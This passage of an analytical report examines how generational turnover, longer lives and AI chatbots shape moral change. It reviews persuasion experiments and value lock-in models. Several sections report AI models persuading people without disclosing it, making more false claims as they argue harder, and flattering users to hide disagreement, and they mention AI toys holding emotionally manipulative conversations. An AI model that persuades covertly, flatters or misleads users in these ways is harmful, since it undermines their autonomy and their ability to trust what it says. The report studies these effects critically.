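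In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes from such cases that the great majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. Moral questions rarely produce anything as decisive as the geological evidence of 1966, so we should expect less agreement on them. Another contributor to the collection accepts that new people matter but thinks science depends on the arrival of talented newcomers, such as the young Einstein, rather than on the deaths of old opponents, which Planck emphasized. In the model above, arrivals and deaths matter equally, since replacement continues at half its usual pace when deaths stop and newcomers keep coming.

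Young researchers seem more willing to try new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* examines nearly all biomedical papers published since 1946 and finds that younger researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas. But the teams most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory. So a field would lose something with fewer young people, and possibly with fewer old ones too.

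### Holding views and holding power

The best-known test of Planck's remark measured what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. Publications in the two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, so any later difference was probably caused by the deaths.

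After a leading scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent compared with the other subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked in the most-cited 1 percent for their year rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

Most of the people who wrote the extra papers were scientists who had been working in other fields, not old rivals or a new generation. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had deliberately kept them out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 leading scientists sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want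 to challenge a famous figure. Their papers increased by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists. After the deaths of the others, the increase was only about 4 percent, too small to distinguish from no change.

After the scientists died, their allies could still make it hard for outsiders to enter a field. Outsiders entered less often where the scientists' former collaborators sat on funding panels or received a larger share of the subfield's grants, although these comparisons are less certain than the main result.

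These findings partly support Koplin and Gyngell's premise about power, but they don't show that anyone's opinions were fixed. The newcomers to a subfield were already alive and had ideas to contribute, and they became more willing to enter it. If moral change works the same way, a society where everyone is willing to reconsider their views could still stagnate because a few prominent people discourage others from speaking up. Retirement might then help as much as death, though the study looked only at deaths, and a retired leader can still be intimidating.

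The result also has limits. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young, while the deaths of older ones had a small and uncertain effect. The outsiders' total output did not increase, because they wrote less in their previous fields. Their papers generally added new approaches without overturning established beliefs in the subfield, so they fit poorly with the triumph over opponents that Planck described.

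### Older voters and older leaders

Adults in modern societies already live somewhat longer than they used to. *Facts and Fictions About an Aging America* (MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Aging Society, 2009) reports that the share of Americans surviving past 65 rose from 42 percent for those born in 1900 to 83 percent by 2000. Part of that gain came from fewer childhood deaths, which don't affect how long adults remain in the population. Still, American views on race, gender and same-sex relations changed greatly while people were living longer, so a moderate increase in lifespan evidently doesn't prevent moral change.

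Older people now have more weight in elections too. *Generations* reports that the share of Americans aged 65 and over is growing, and that turnout, which once declined after midlife, now stays almost level. *A Near Electoral Majority of Pensioners* (2007) argues that parties of all kinds adjust to what older voters care about, citing a Republican president who proposed a prescription drug benefit for people over 65. The greater weight of older voters therefore needn't move votes from one party to another.

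Older voters don't simply demand more for themselves, however. Silverstein, Angelelli and Parrott's *Changing Attitudes Toward Aging Policy in the United States* found that older Americans became less favorable to expanding Social Security, the public pension system, between 1986 and 1997. All of this evidence concerns public spending. It suggests that an aging electorate could affect which moral questions politicians take up, but it doesn't show how older voters would answer them.

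Evidence about long-serving leaders is thinner. Barnett imagines the same people still running the largest technology companies after thirty years, but offers no data on how that would affect values. Bradshaw addresses the obvious fear of a dictator who never dies, citing a paper by Anders Sandberg which found that life extension would have lengthened past dictatorships only slightly on average. Bradshaw adds that this average may matter less than the risk that one unusually capable dictator could stay in power for a very long time and do enormous damage.

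The earlier model shows why rules about when people leave office matter. Suppose again that $b$ is 0.5, and that people hold powerful posts from age 48 to 68. On average, their views are then 20 points behind the newest cohort's, and the public's are 15 points behind. If people live to 138 and keep these posts until 128, the leaders are 35 points behind and the public 30. But if they still have to leave at 68, the leaders are only 20 points behind, so they hold newer views than the public does. Bradshaw suggests term limits for more kinds of official and academic posts. Term limits would help less if the posts then went to other 120-year-olds. An AI system that never had to retire would need a similar rule.

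Unequal access to treatment could also leave power with people who don't share the public's opinions. In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, the philosopher Michael Blake (2025) worries about a society in which the rich live to 160 and the poor to 80. He argues that people recognize one another as equals partly because they reach the same milestones at about the same ages. Without that shared course of life, the rich might come to see the poor as a different kind of creature and take their interests less seriously. Koplin and Gyngell address the general complaint about inequality, arguing that withholding treatment from the rich wouldn't help the poor and that prices would probably fall.

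Until prices fell, survey averages could hide much of the problem. Suppose that one person in ten in every cohort lives to 138 and everyone else dies at 78. In the model, the public as a whole is about 18 points behind the newest cohort, compared with 15 before. The long-lived are 30 points behind, and if they are also the richest, their influence is probably far out of proportion to their numbers.

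## How lasting is persuasion, by people and by AI?

If generations turned over more slowly, moral change would depend more on persuading adults. Surveys can show that adults changed their minds, but they rarely show why, or how much of an argument's effect lasted. Experiments are better at this because researchers randomly choose who has a persuasive conversation and who talks about something else, then ask both groups the same questions days or months later. If the groups still differ by more than chance would explain, the persuasion has lasted at least that long.

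### Ten minutes on the doorstep

A 2014 study in the journal *Science* reported that short conversations lastingly changed views on gay marriage. The journal retracted it after the study's first author admitted to falsifying some of the details, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had found the problems while trying to repeat the study, then ran their own experiment.

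In Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), 56 canvassers reached 501 voters in the Miami area. Some voters, chosen at random, had a ten-minute conversation about transgender people, while the others talked about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how that resembled what transgender people go through.

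These conversations raised voters' warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", more than the 8.5 points by which Americans' feelings toward gay men and lesbians warmed between 1998 and 2012. The voters were still more accepting three months later. The researchers also showed everyone an ad attacking a law that protects transgender people from discrimination. Support for the law fell both among voters who had had the conversations and among those who hadn't. By the last survey, the ad's effect had faded, but the first group still supported the law more, by a margin that was barely statistically significant.

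Later trials found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, reported three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, averaged over all follow-up surveys. These averages include people who answered the door or phone but declined to talk for long, so the effect on people who took part was somewhat larger.

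| Subject | Voters reached | Average effect | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | 501 | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Unauthorized immigrants | 2,374 | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, four other cities | 1,858 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | 0.04 | 1 month |

A single conversation with a stranger moved people by 0.08, at least for a few months. That effect is small, but it is about as much as the average adult in Lersch's panels changed in a decade. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions.

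In the immigration trial, some voters heard only arguments and corrections of common misconceptions, and their views didn't detectably change. The conversations that did change views also included an exchange of personal stories, in which the canvasser listened without judging. These conversations lasted about 11 minutes, compared with 5 for the ones without stories, so the extra time might have helped too. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later compared different kinds of storytelling. Its evidence supports "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

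### What makes chatbots persuasive

Research on lasting persuasion by AI grew quickly after a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. People who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to GPT-4, which replied to those reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still that low two months later. However, conspiracy theories are factual claims, which a chatbot can rebut more directly than it can moral views.

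In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political issue for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details, that participant's odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than humans. The researchers last measured opinions right after the debate, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted.

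Elections are a hard test of persuasion because many voters already have a firm preference. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants, and the conversations lasted about six minutes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 toward Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and that Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one.

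About a third of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). As Nature Asia (2025) points out, the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the same would happen in an ordinary campaign.

In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults each talk with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 British political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

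Models were more persuasive when they gave facts, or claims that sounded like facts. A model told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, much less than Salvi and colleagues' result would suggest. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

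Many of the claims were false. When GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

The doorstep trials seem to show the opposite, since arguments alone did nothing there and stories helped. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use "deep canvassing", the style of conversation from those trials, the models were less persuasive than with the general instruction. This may be partly because a chatbot has no life of its own to tell stories about. The topics also differed, since the canvassers were trying to change how people felt about a stigmatized group, while the chatbots mostly argued about policies on issues such as housing or taxes. We therefore can't assume that presenting many facts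 is the best way to change a moral view.

### What was left after ten months

Some of the same researchers compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included top performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

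The advantage came largely from speed. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on political issues, 2,782 people gave their opinions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. The table shows the effects in points out of 100, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

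| Persuader | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This doesn't show that views last longer when they come from an AI. The AI's remaining effect may have been detectable only because its initial effect was larger. If a seventh of the humans' effect had also survived, it would have been about 1 point, which is well within the interval.

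Persuasion to act faded as well. In a fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7. When the same people received another £1 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

The effects of the doorstep conversations appear to have lasted better. In the immigration trial, the effect on policy views was 0.11 standard deviations after a week and 0.08 after about four and a half months. But the first survey began days after the conversation, so it would have missed any effect that faded overnight. The AI experiments first measured the shift within minutes, when it was probably largest.

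### Can a chatbot change moral judgments?

Most of these experiments were about policies or candidates. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgments directly. The participants were 53 people in Hong Kong with a mean age of 23. Each rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again.

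For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to shift the participant's judgment without saying so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios a third time.

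| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The strictness row includes fewer people because many participants never gave a low rating to a scenario the persuasive chatbot discussed. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance.

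The chatbot had less influence on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Their views shifted slightly overall right after the conversations, but this shift was gone two weeks later, although by then people who had heard arguments for strictness favored more punishment. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing for something.

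A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where many would have moved anyway. Suppose a student would usually give the manager a 6 but happens to say 8 today. The chatbot argues for leniency, and two weeks later she says 6. She might have done so without the conversation, because people who give an unusually high answer tend to give a more typical one the next time, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

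The neutral conversations don't rule it out on their own. They followed both high and low ratings, so movements toward the middle would largely cancel out in the average. The study's overall "persuasion index" has a similar weakness. After persuasive conversations, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction, usually toward the middle, as positive. After neutral ones, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, wherever the rating started.

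Teng and colleagues therefore also separated control ratings that began above 5 from those that began below it. Right after the conversations, ratings had moved in the persuasive condition but not in either control group, which is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the control ratings that began above 5 also fell, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same.

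So by the end, high ratings had fallen with or without persuasion. The check measures only changes after the conversation, not the whole change from the first rating to the third, so it doesn't show how much of the two-week shift the chatbot caused. For low ratings, the check found no clear difference over those two weeks, but it included only about 20 people.

Another experiment avoids the problem because participants' first answers did not determine which way the chatbot tried to persuade them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall welfare. Regression to the mean would affect both groups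 equally, so it can't produce a gap between them.

Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on a measure of deontological thinking. Two weeks later the gap was 0.53. They also scored lower on utilitarian thinking, by 0.98 standard deviations right after the discussions and 0.73 two weeks later. These are large effects. The participants' mean age was 32, so they were not mostly students.

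But everyone answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot without adopting its principles more generally. About a fifth of participants did not complete all three rounds.

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about 11 possible new policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. They estimate that the deontological chatbot reduced support for nearly all of these policies by strengthening people's deontological thinking, although it had never discussed the policies. A chatbot might therefore affect people's political views without mentioning politics. The participants answered right after the dilemmas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

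AI may also change how firmly people hold their views. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a conversation with an AI increased intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The increase was just as large two weeks later. If it lasted longer, it might make people easier to persuade of both good and bad ideas.

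### When has someone's baseline moved?

Two weeks is too short to tell a lasting change from a slow return to an old view. One equation covers the settled dispositions model, the active updating model and everything between them:

$$\text{effect after } t \text{ months} = E\,[\,s + (1-s)\,r^t\,]$$

Here $E$ is the immediate effect, $s$ is the share of it that lasts for good, and $r$ is the proportion of the rest that survives each month. The settled dispositions model predicts that the whole effect eventually fades ($s = 0$), while the active updating model predicts that none of it does ($s = 1$).

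The British experiments suggest a small value of $s$. In the 2025 study, about 40 percent of the effect remained after one month. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, about 1 percent would have remained after five months and practically nothing after ten. In the 2026 study, about 15 percent remained, so some of the shift probably fades much more slowly than the rest, or doesn't fade at all. The two studies used different models and issues, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate. The value of $s$ would be about 0.15 if the remaining effect is permanent, and lower if it is still shrinking.

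An average of 1.9 points could also come from a few people who changed permanently while the rest returned to their original views. That would fit the panel surveys.

A single follow-up can't show whether a baseline has moved, because the effect it measures may still be fading. Researchers would need to find the same difference between the persuaded and control groups in at least two late follow-ups. Follow-ups one and two years after the conversation would be a reasonable minimum, but two and four years would be better because interviews in the General Social Survey panels were also two years apart.

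They would also need many more people. The ten-month estimate of 1.9 points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a later fall to 1 point would be hard to detect. Reducing the margin to half a point with the same design would require more than 20,000 people to answer the follow-up.

Most of these experiments also tested a single session, whereas many people talk to chatbots every week. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset built to study repeated exposure. Its participants discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model every week for four weeks.

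Repeated conversations could keep a person's opinion shifted even if the baseline never moved. Suppose a monthly conversation with a chatbot pushes someone's opinion up by 10 points, and 40 percent of any shift survives until the next conversation. After several months, the person's opinion will swing between about 7 and 17 points above the baseline for as long as the conversations continue. In a survey, this would look like a lasting change of mind, but it would fade within months if the conversations stopped or the chatbot began to argue differently.

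### Small effects on a billion people

Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. If one in a hundred of those 1.2 billion discussed a contested moral question with a chatbot in a given week, that would be 12 million conversations. This equals the combined career total of 1,200 canvassers as experienced as the professionals in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

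At that scale, even a small lasting effect could matter. If everyone's views moved by 1.9 points and stayed there, the change would be comparable to what replacement added to American acceptance of same-sex relations in four to six years. (The units aren't quite the same, since one figure is an average on an agreement scale and the other is a share of people.)

The effects would probably be smaller in practice. The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, while people usually ask a chatbot for help with something else. Participants were paid for conversations that often lasted ten minutes or more, and many people would not spend that long arguing about politics with a chatbot in their own time. If different chatbots favored different sides, many of their effects would also cancel out.

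The effects of persuasion would not cancel out if one widely used model leaned the same way in millions of conversations. Canvassers and preachers have always influenced people, but they disagree with one another, and none of them talks to a tenth of humanity every week.

### Children and the delay in the evidence

The persuasion experiments described above all recruited adults, so we can't infer from them how chatbots affect children's values. The participants in the Hong Kong study were the closest in age to children, with a mean age of 23. They were still in or near their impressionable years, so even if their judgments shifted permanently, we couldn't assume the same would happen to people aged fifty. We also couldn't assume that a twelve-year-old would respond as they did.

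In a Pew Research Center survey in the fall of 2025, about two thirds of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so daily. An earlier Pew survey found that 26 percent of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, twice the share of the year before. Younger children may encounter AI in toys, and Teng and colleagues mention warnings that some AI toys hold emotionally manipulative conversations. None of this shows how regular use affects a child's moral views.

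The effect could be larger in children than in adults, even if the chatbot never tries to persuade. A child who asks about euthanasia may be meeting the question for the first time, so the chatbot's explanation could become part of the view the child later returns to. Explaining a war, summarizing a novel or helping with an essay on animal testing also involves moral choices. And a child may talk to a chatbot tutor for years rather than nine minutes.

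Surveys of adults would be slow to detect such an effect, because children enter them only at eighteen. By then their views have already formed, so researchers would see a difference between cohorts but no sign of anyone changing their mind.

A hypothetical example shows how long this could take. Suppose that growing up with chatbots makes Americans born from 2015 onward 10 points more favorable to some practice. The oldest of them turn 18 in 2033. By the end of 2037, those born from 2015 to 2019 will be adults, but they will make up only about 8 percent of the adult population, so they will have raised average opinion by less than 1 point. A survey of 2,500 adults would include about 200 of them. If researchers compared them with 200 people born in the previous five years, a 10-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance.

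It would be harder still to show that AI caused the gap. These children will also have had different schools, politics and family lives from the previous cohort's, and so many will have used chatbots that there may be few non-users to compare them with. Developers will probably have retired the models they used years before. Researchers could learn more, and sooner, if schools introduced AI tutors at different times, chosen at random. They could then ask pupils the same moral questions before they started using the tutor, while they were using it, and in their twenties.

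## How could AI hold moral views where they are now?

AI could keep a society's moral views in place as well as persuade people of new ones. For example, a chatbot tutor that never changed would teach the pupils of 2050 the moral views of 2026. A model trained on past text and human ratings may repeat the views in them to everyone who uses it. A personal assistant may keep drawing its user back toward their earlier views. An AI system, or an institution run by one, may keep enforcing goals after the people who chose them are dead.

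Writers use "value lock-in" for all three possibilities, although the time scales are very different. A chatbot might be a few years out of date, while some philosophers think an institution run by AI could last for millions of years. The evidence differs too. Researchers have seen models repeat old prejudices, but the case for the other two possibilities rests mostly on mathematics and on arguments about technology that doesn't exist yet.

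### Models trained on old text

The clearest examples are models that researchers deliberately confined to old text. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a chatbot they trained on English text from before 1931. They warn that the model reflects the culture and values of its sources and can offend users, although some later facts leaked in.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern keeper who spreads drunkenness. Because the prompt named the topic, this shows that the model can reproduce the prejudice, but not how often it would do so without such a prompt.

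Ordinary chatbots learn from much newer text, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. But those texts and ratings also come from a particular time. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model could preserve temporary norms after society had changed. One of its examples is the word "queer", a slur that gay people reclaimed. A model that had learned only the older meaning might make it harder for people to change how the word is used.

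The delay could matter in court. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) finds that models can reproduce many patterns in how ordinary people judge what is reasonable, a standard that judges and juries often have to apply. But it warns of a "democratic lag", in which the models represent past majorities, and asks whether a model trained before #MeToo should help to judge conduct in 2025. It recommends retraining models regularly for some uses and avoiding them where attitudes are changing quickly.

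For most moral questions, a few years' delay would make little difference. Suppose a model's picture of public opinion is three years old. It would be less than 1 percentage point behind on the median question in Rosenfeld's analysis, and about 5 points behind on a question that moved as fast as American support for same-sex marriage did, on average, between 1988 and 2016. The delay would be longer if decades of older text outweighed the recent material, or if developers stopped retraining.

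*ProgressGym* (2024) argues that current alignment methods make lock-in more likely because they ignore how values change. The project trained 18 models on text from different centuries between 1221 and 2022 so that researchers could test whether AI can learn from past moral progress.

In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either talkie, a model with old views, or GPT-5.5, a current one, and predict how it would judge morally contested situations. Those who had talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. But they knew their model was from another time. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for advice gets no such warning and may mistake an outdated view for a current one.

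### Assistants that remember what people used to think

A personal assistant could hold each user to a different set of old views. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a society in which everyone has such an assistant. They represent a person's values as a point in space, $V$. The assistant keeps a record of those values, $M$, and the environment has a point of its own, $E$, which stands for the values that would serve people best under current conditions. At each step, the three change as follows:

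$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t) + c(N_t - V_t) + \text{random change}$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t)$$

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + \text{drift}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls its user toward the record, not the age effect of earlier sections. The user also learns from current conditions at rate $w$ and moves toward $N$, the average values of friends and other contacts, at rate $c$. The assistant updates its record at rate $\lambda$. The simulations usually run 1,000 pairs of users and assistants for 10,000 steps, with values that vary along 60 dimensions.

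To find out how far behind people fall, we can leave out the random changes, which average to zero. We can also leave out social influence, because it draws people together without moving their average if they all face the same environment. Suppose that the environment moves at a constant speed $v$. Eventually, users and records move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The record can keep up only if $\lambda(V - M) = v$, so it trails the user by $v/\lambda$. The user keeps up only if learning from the environment outweighs the assistant's pull by exactly $v$:

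$$w(E - V) - \alpha\frac{v}{\lambda} = v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

The fraction in front of $v$ is the delay in steps. A delay of 40 means that people hold the values that suited the world 40 steps ago. With $w$ at 0.05, the results are:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Speed at which its record updates (λ) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 0.1 | 20 |
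| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |

The same formula can be written as $(1 + \alpha/\lambda)/w$. People would be $1/w$ steps behind even without the assistant. The assistant adds to this lag in proportion to $\alpha/\lambda$, the ratio of how strongly it pulls people to how fast it learns. A persuasive assistant does little harm by this measure if its record is up to date.

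The steps have no fixed length, and nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $w$ for real users. If a step were a year and $\lambda$ were 0.1, the assistant would take almost seven years to close half the gap between its record and the new view of a user who had changed her mind and stuck with it. An assistant that relied mainly on its conversations from the past few months would learn much faster. With a $\lambda$ of 1, the delay at $\alpha = 0.1$ is only 22 steps.

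In this version of the model, moral views change as fast as the environment but lag behind it, much as they did in the earlier model of longer human lives. Tomašev and colleagues still call this result value lock-in.

### Shocks and trust traps

The environment can also change suddenly, as it might after a new invention or an ecological crisis. The assistant's record still describes the user's old values, so for a while the assistant pulls the user back toward them as the user learns new ones. In one simulated shock, people with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 recovered quickly, while people with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 were still far behind when the simulation ended 120 steps later.

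The equations imply that the second group would recover slowly, although Tomašev and colleagues describe it as trapped. With $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, as before, and no further drift, people would close 90 percent of the gap in about 46 steps without AI, 98 steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 287 steps at $\alpha = 0.5$.

People might notice that an assistant was out of date and stop using it. In the model, the probability that they use it is

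$$P = e^{-\gamma d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's record, and $\gamma$ is how much disagreement bothers the user. What matters is whether the two agree with each other, not whether either suits current conditions. This can produce what the paper calls a *trust trap*. A user and an assistant may fall behind together, and because they still agree, the user sees no reason to stop.

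Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding disagreement. If $\gamma$ is 5 and $d$ is 0.5, the user turns to the assistant about 29 percent of the time. If flattery hides four fifths of the disagreement's effect, the figure rises to 78 percent.

In the basic model, however, $P$ affects only how well people do, because they delegate tasks to the assistant. It doesn't appear in the equation for their values, so an assistant pulls on the values of someone who almost never uses it as much as on those of someone who uses it all day. The model therefore probably overstates how long people would stay attached to an assistant that no longer suited them.

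### When the pace itself slows

Two extensions in the paper come closer to a real freeze. The first lets institutions respond to public opinion, so that the environment depends partly on what people already think. If people are slow to change, the environment changes more slowly too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". The environment then moves at

$$\frac{v}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)},$$

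where $v$ is the speed at which outside causes alone would move it and $\kappa$ is how quickly institutions follow opinion. Suppose that $\kappa$ and $w$ are both 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Institutions that follow opinion halve the speed of change even without AI. With AI, it falls to a third at $\alpha = 0.1$ and to a seventh at $\alpha = 0.5$.

The other extension gives every assistant some fixed values chosen by its developer. The assistant's record then settles between these values and the user's own. If the developer's values influence the record as strongly as the user's do, with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ at 0.1 and $w$ at 0.05, the equations imply that people's values move half as fast as a steadily drifting environment, so the gap grows for as long as the drift continues. In these equations, fixed values shared by everyone slow moral change permanently, whereas a personal record that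 follows its user causes a delay.

### Is the delay a loss?

The main objection to the model is that it treats the environment's values as the right ones. In the model, people do best when their values match $E$, so anything that pulls them away from $E$ counts as a loss. By that standard, an abolitionist in a society built on slavery would be badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues prove that a fixed $\alpha$ above zero always makes people worse off under steady drift, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that matching $E$ is best.

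The paper acknowledges that conditions might drift in a harmful direction, such as toward weaker protection of human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. Someone who favors laws against anti-gay discrimination, for example, might have been glad if AI assistants had slowed the recent fall in support for those laws. We can use the equations to calculate how long a delay would be, but not to judge whether it would be good or bad.

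### Adding births and deaths

The simulations also keep the same people throughout, which Tomašev and colleagues say makes the model reasonable only over periods shorter than a generation. The extension below, which is new to this report, adds turnover. At each step, a share $\mu$ of the users die and the same number of young people replace them.

Suppose that the newcomers grow up with values that fit the present, but inherit assistants whose records are as old as everyone else's. A school might give new pupils a tutor that had learned from earlier ones, for example. Turnover then adds to the pull of the environment, and the delay becomes

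$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda(w + \mu)}.$$

If the newcomers instead learn their values from the assistants, turnover adds to the pull of the past:

$$\frac{\alpha + \mu + \lambda}{\lambda w}.$$

With $\mu$ at 0.01, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ at 0.1, and $w$ at 0.05, the results are:

| Where newcomers get their values | Steps behind |
|---|---|
| No newcomers | 40 |
| From the present, with new assistants | 28 |
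| From the present, with inherited records | 33 |
| From the assistants | 42 |

Generational replacement therefore speeds up moral change only if the young get enough of their values from somewhere other than the assistants. In the original model, users are 40 steps behind the environment and the assistants' records are 50 steps behind. Young people who take all their values from the records start further behind than the people they replace. If they take part of their values from the records and the rest from the present, turnover still helps as long as less than 80 percent comes from the records.

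Real children also learn from parents, friends and teachers, whose own views may be outdated. Still, the next generation can make up for a delay in adults' moral change only if AI hasn't formed the children's views too.

### When a model learns from its own users

A single model used by everyone might reduce the differences between people that personal records could preserve. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues describe a loop in which a model learns beliefs from people, repeats those beliefs to them, and then learns from the people it has influenced. A user may hear her own opinion back from a chatbot, mistake it for independent support, and become more confident. The model then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to others.

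The paper's mathematical model has one AI and $n$ people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps getting new evidence, so they should eventually find the right answer. But they also count the AI's opinion as separate evidence, although it comes partly from them. If $a$ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $h$ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer whenever

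$$n \times a \times h > 1.$$

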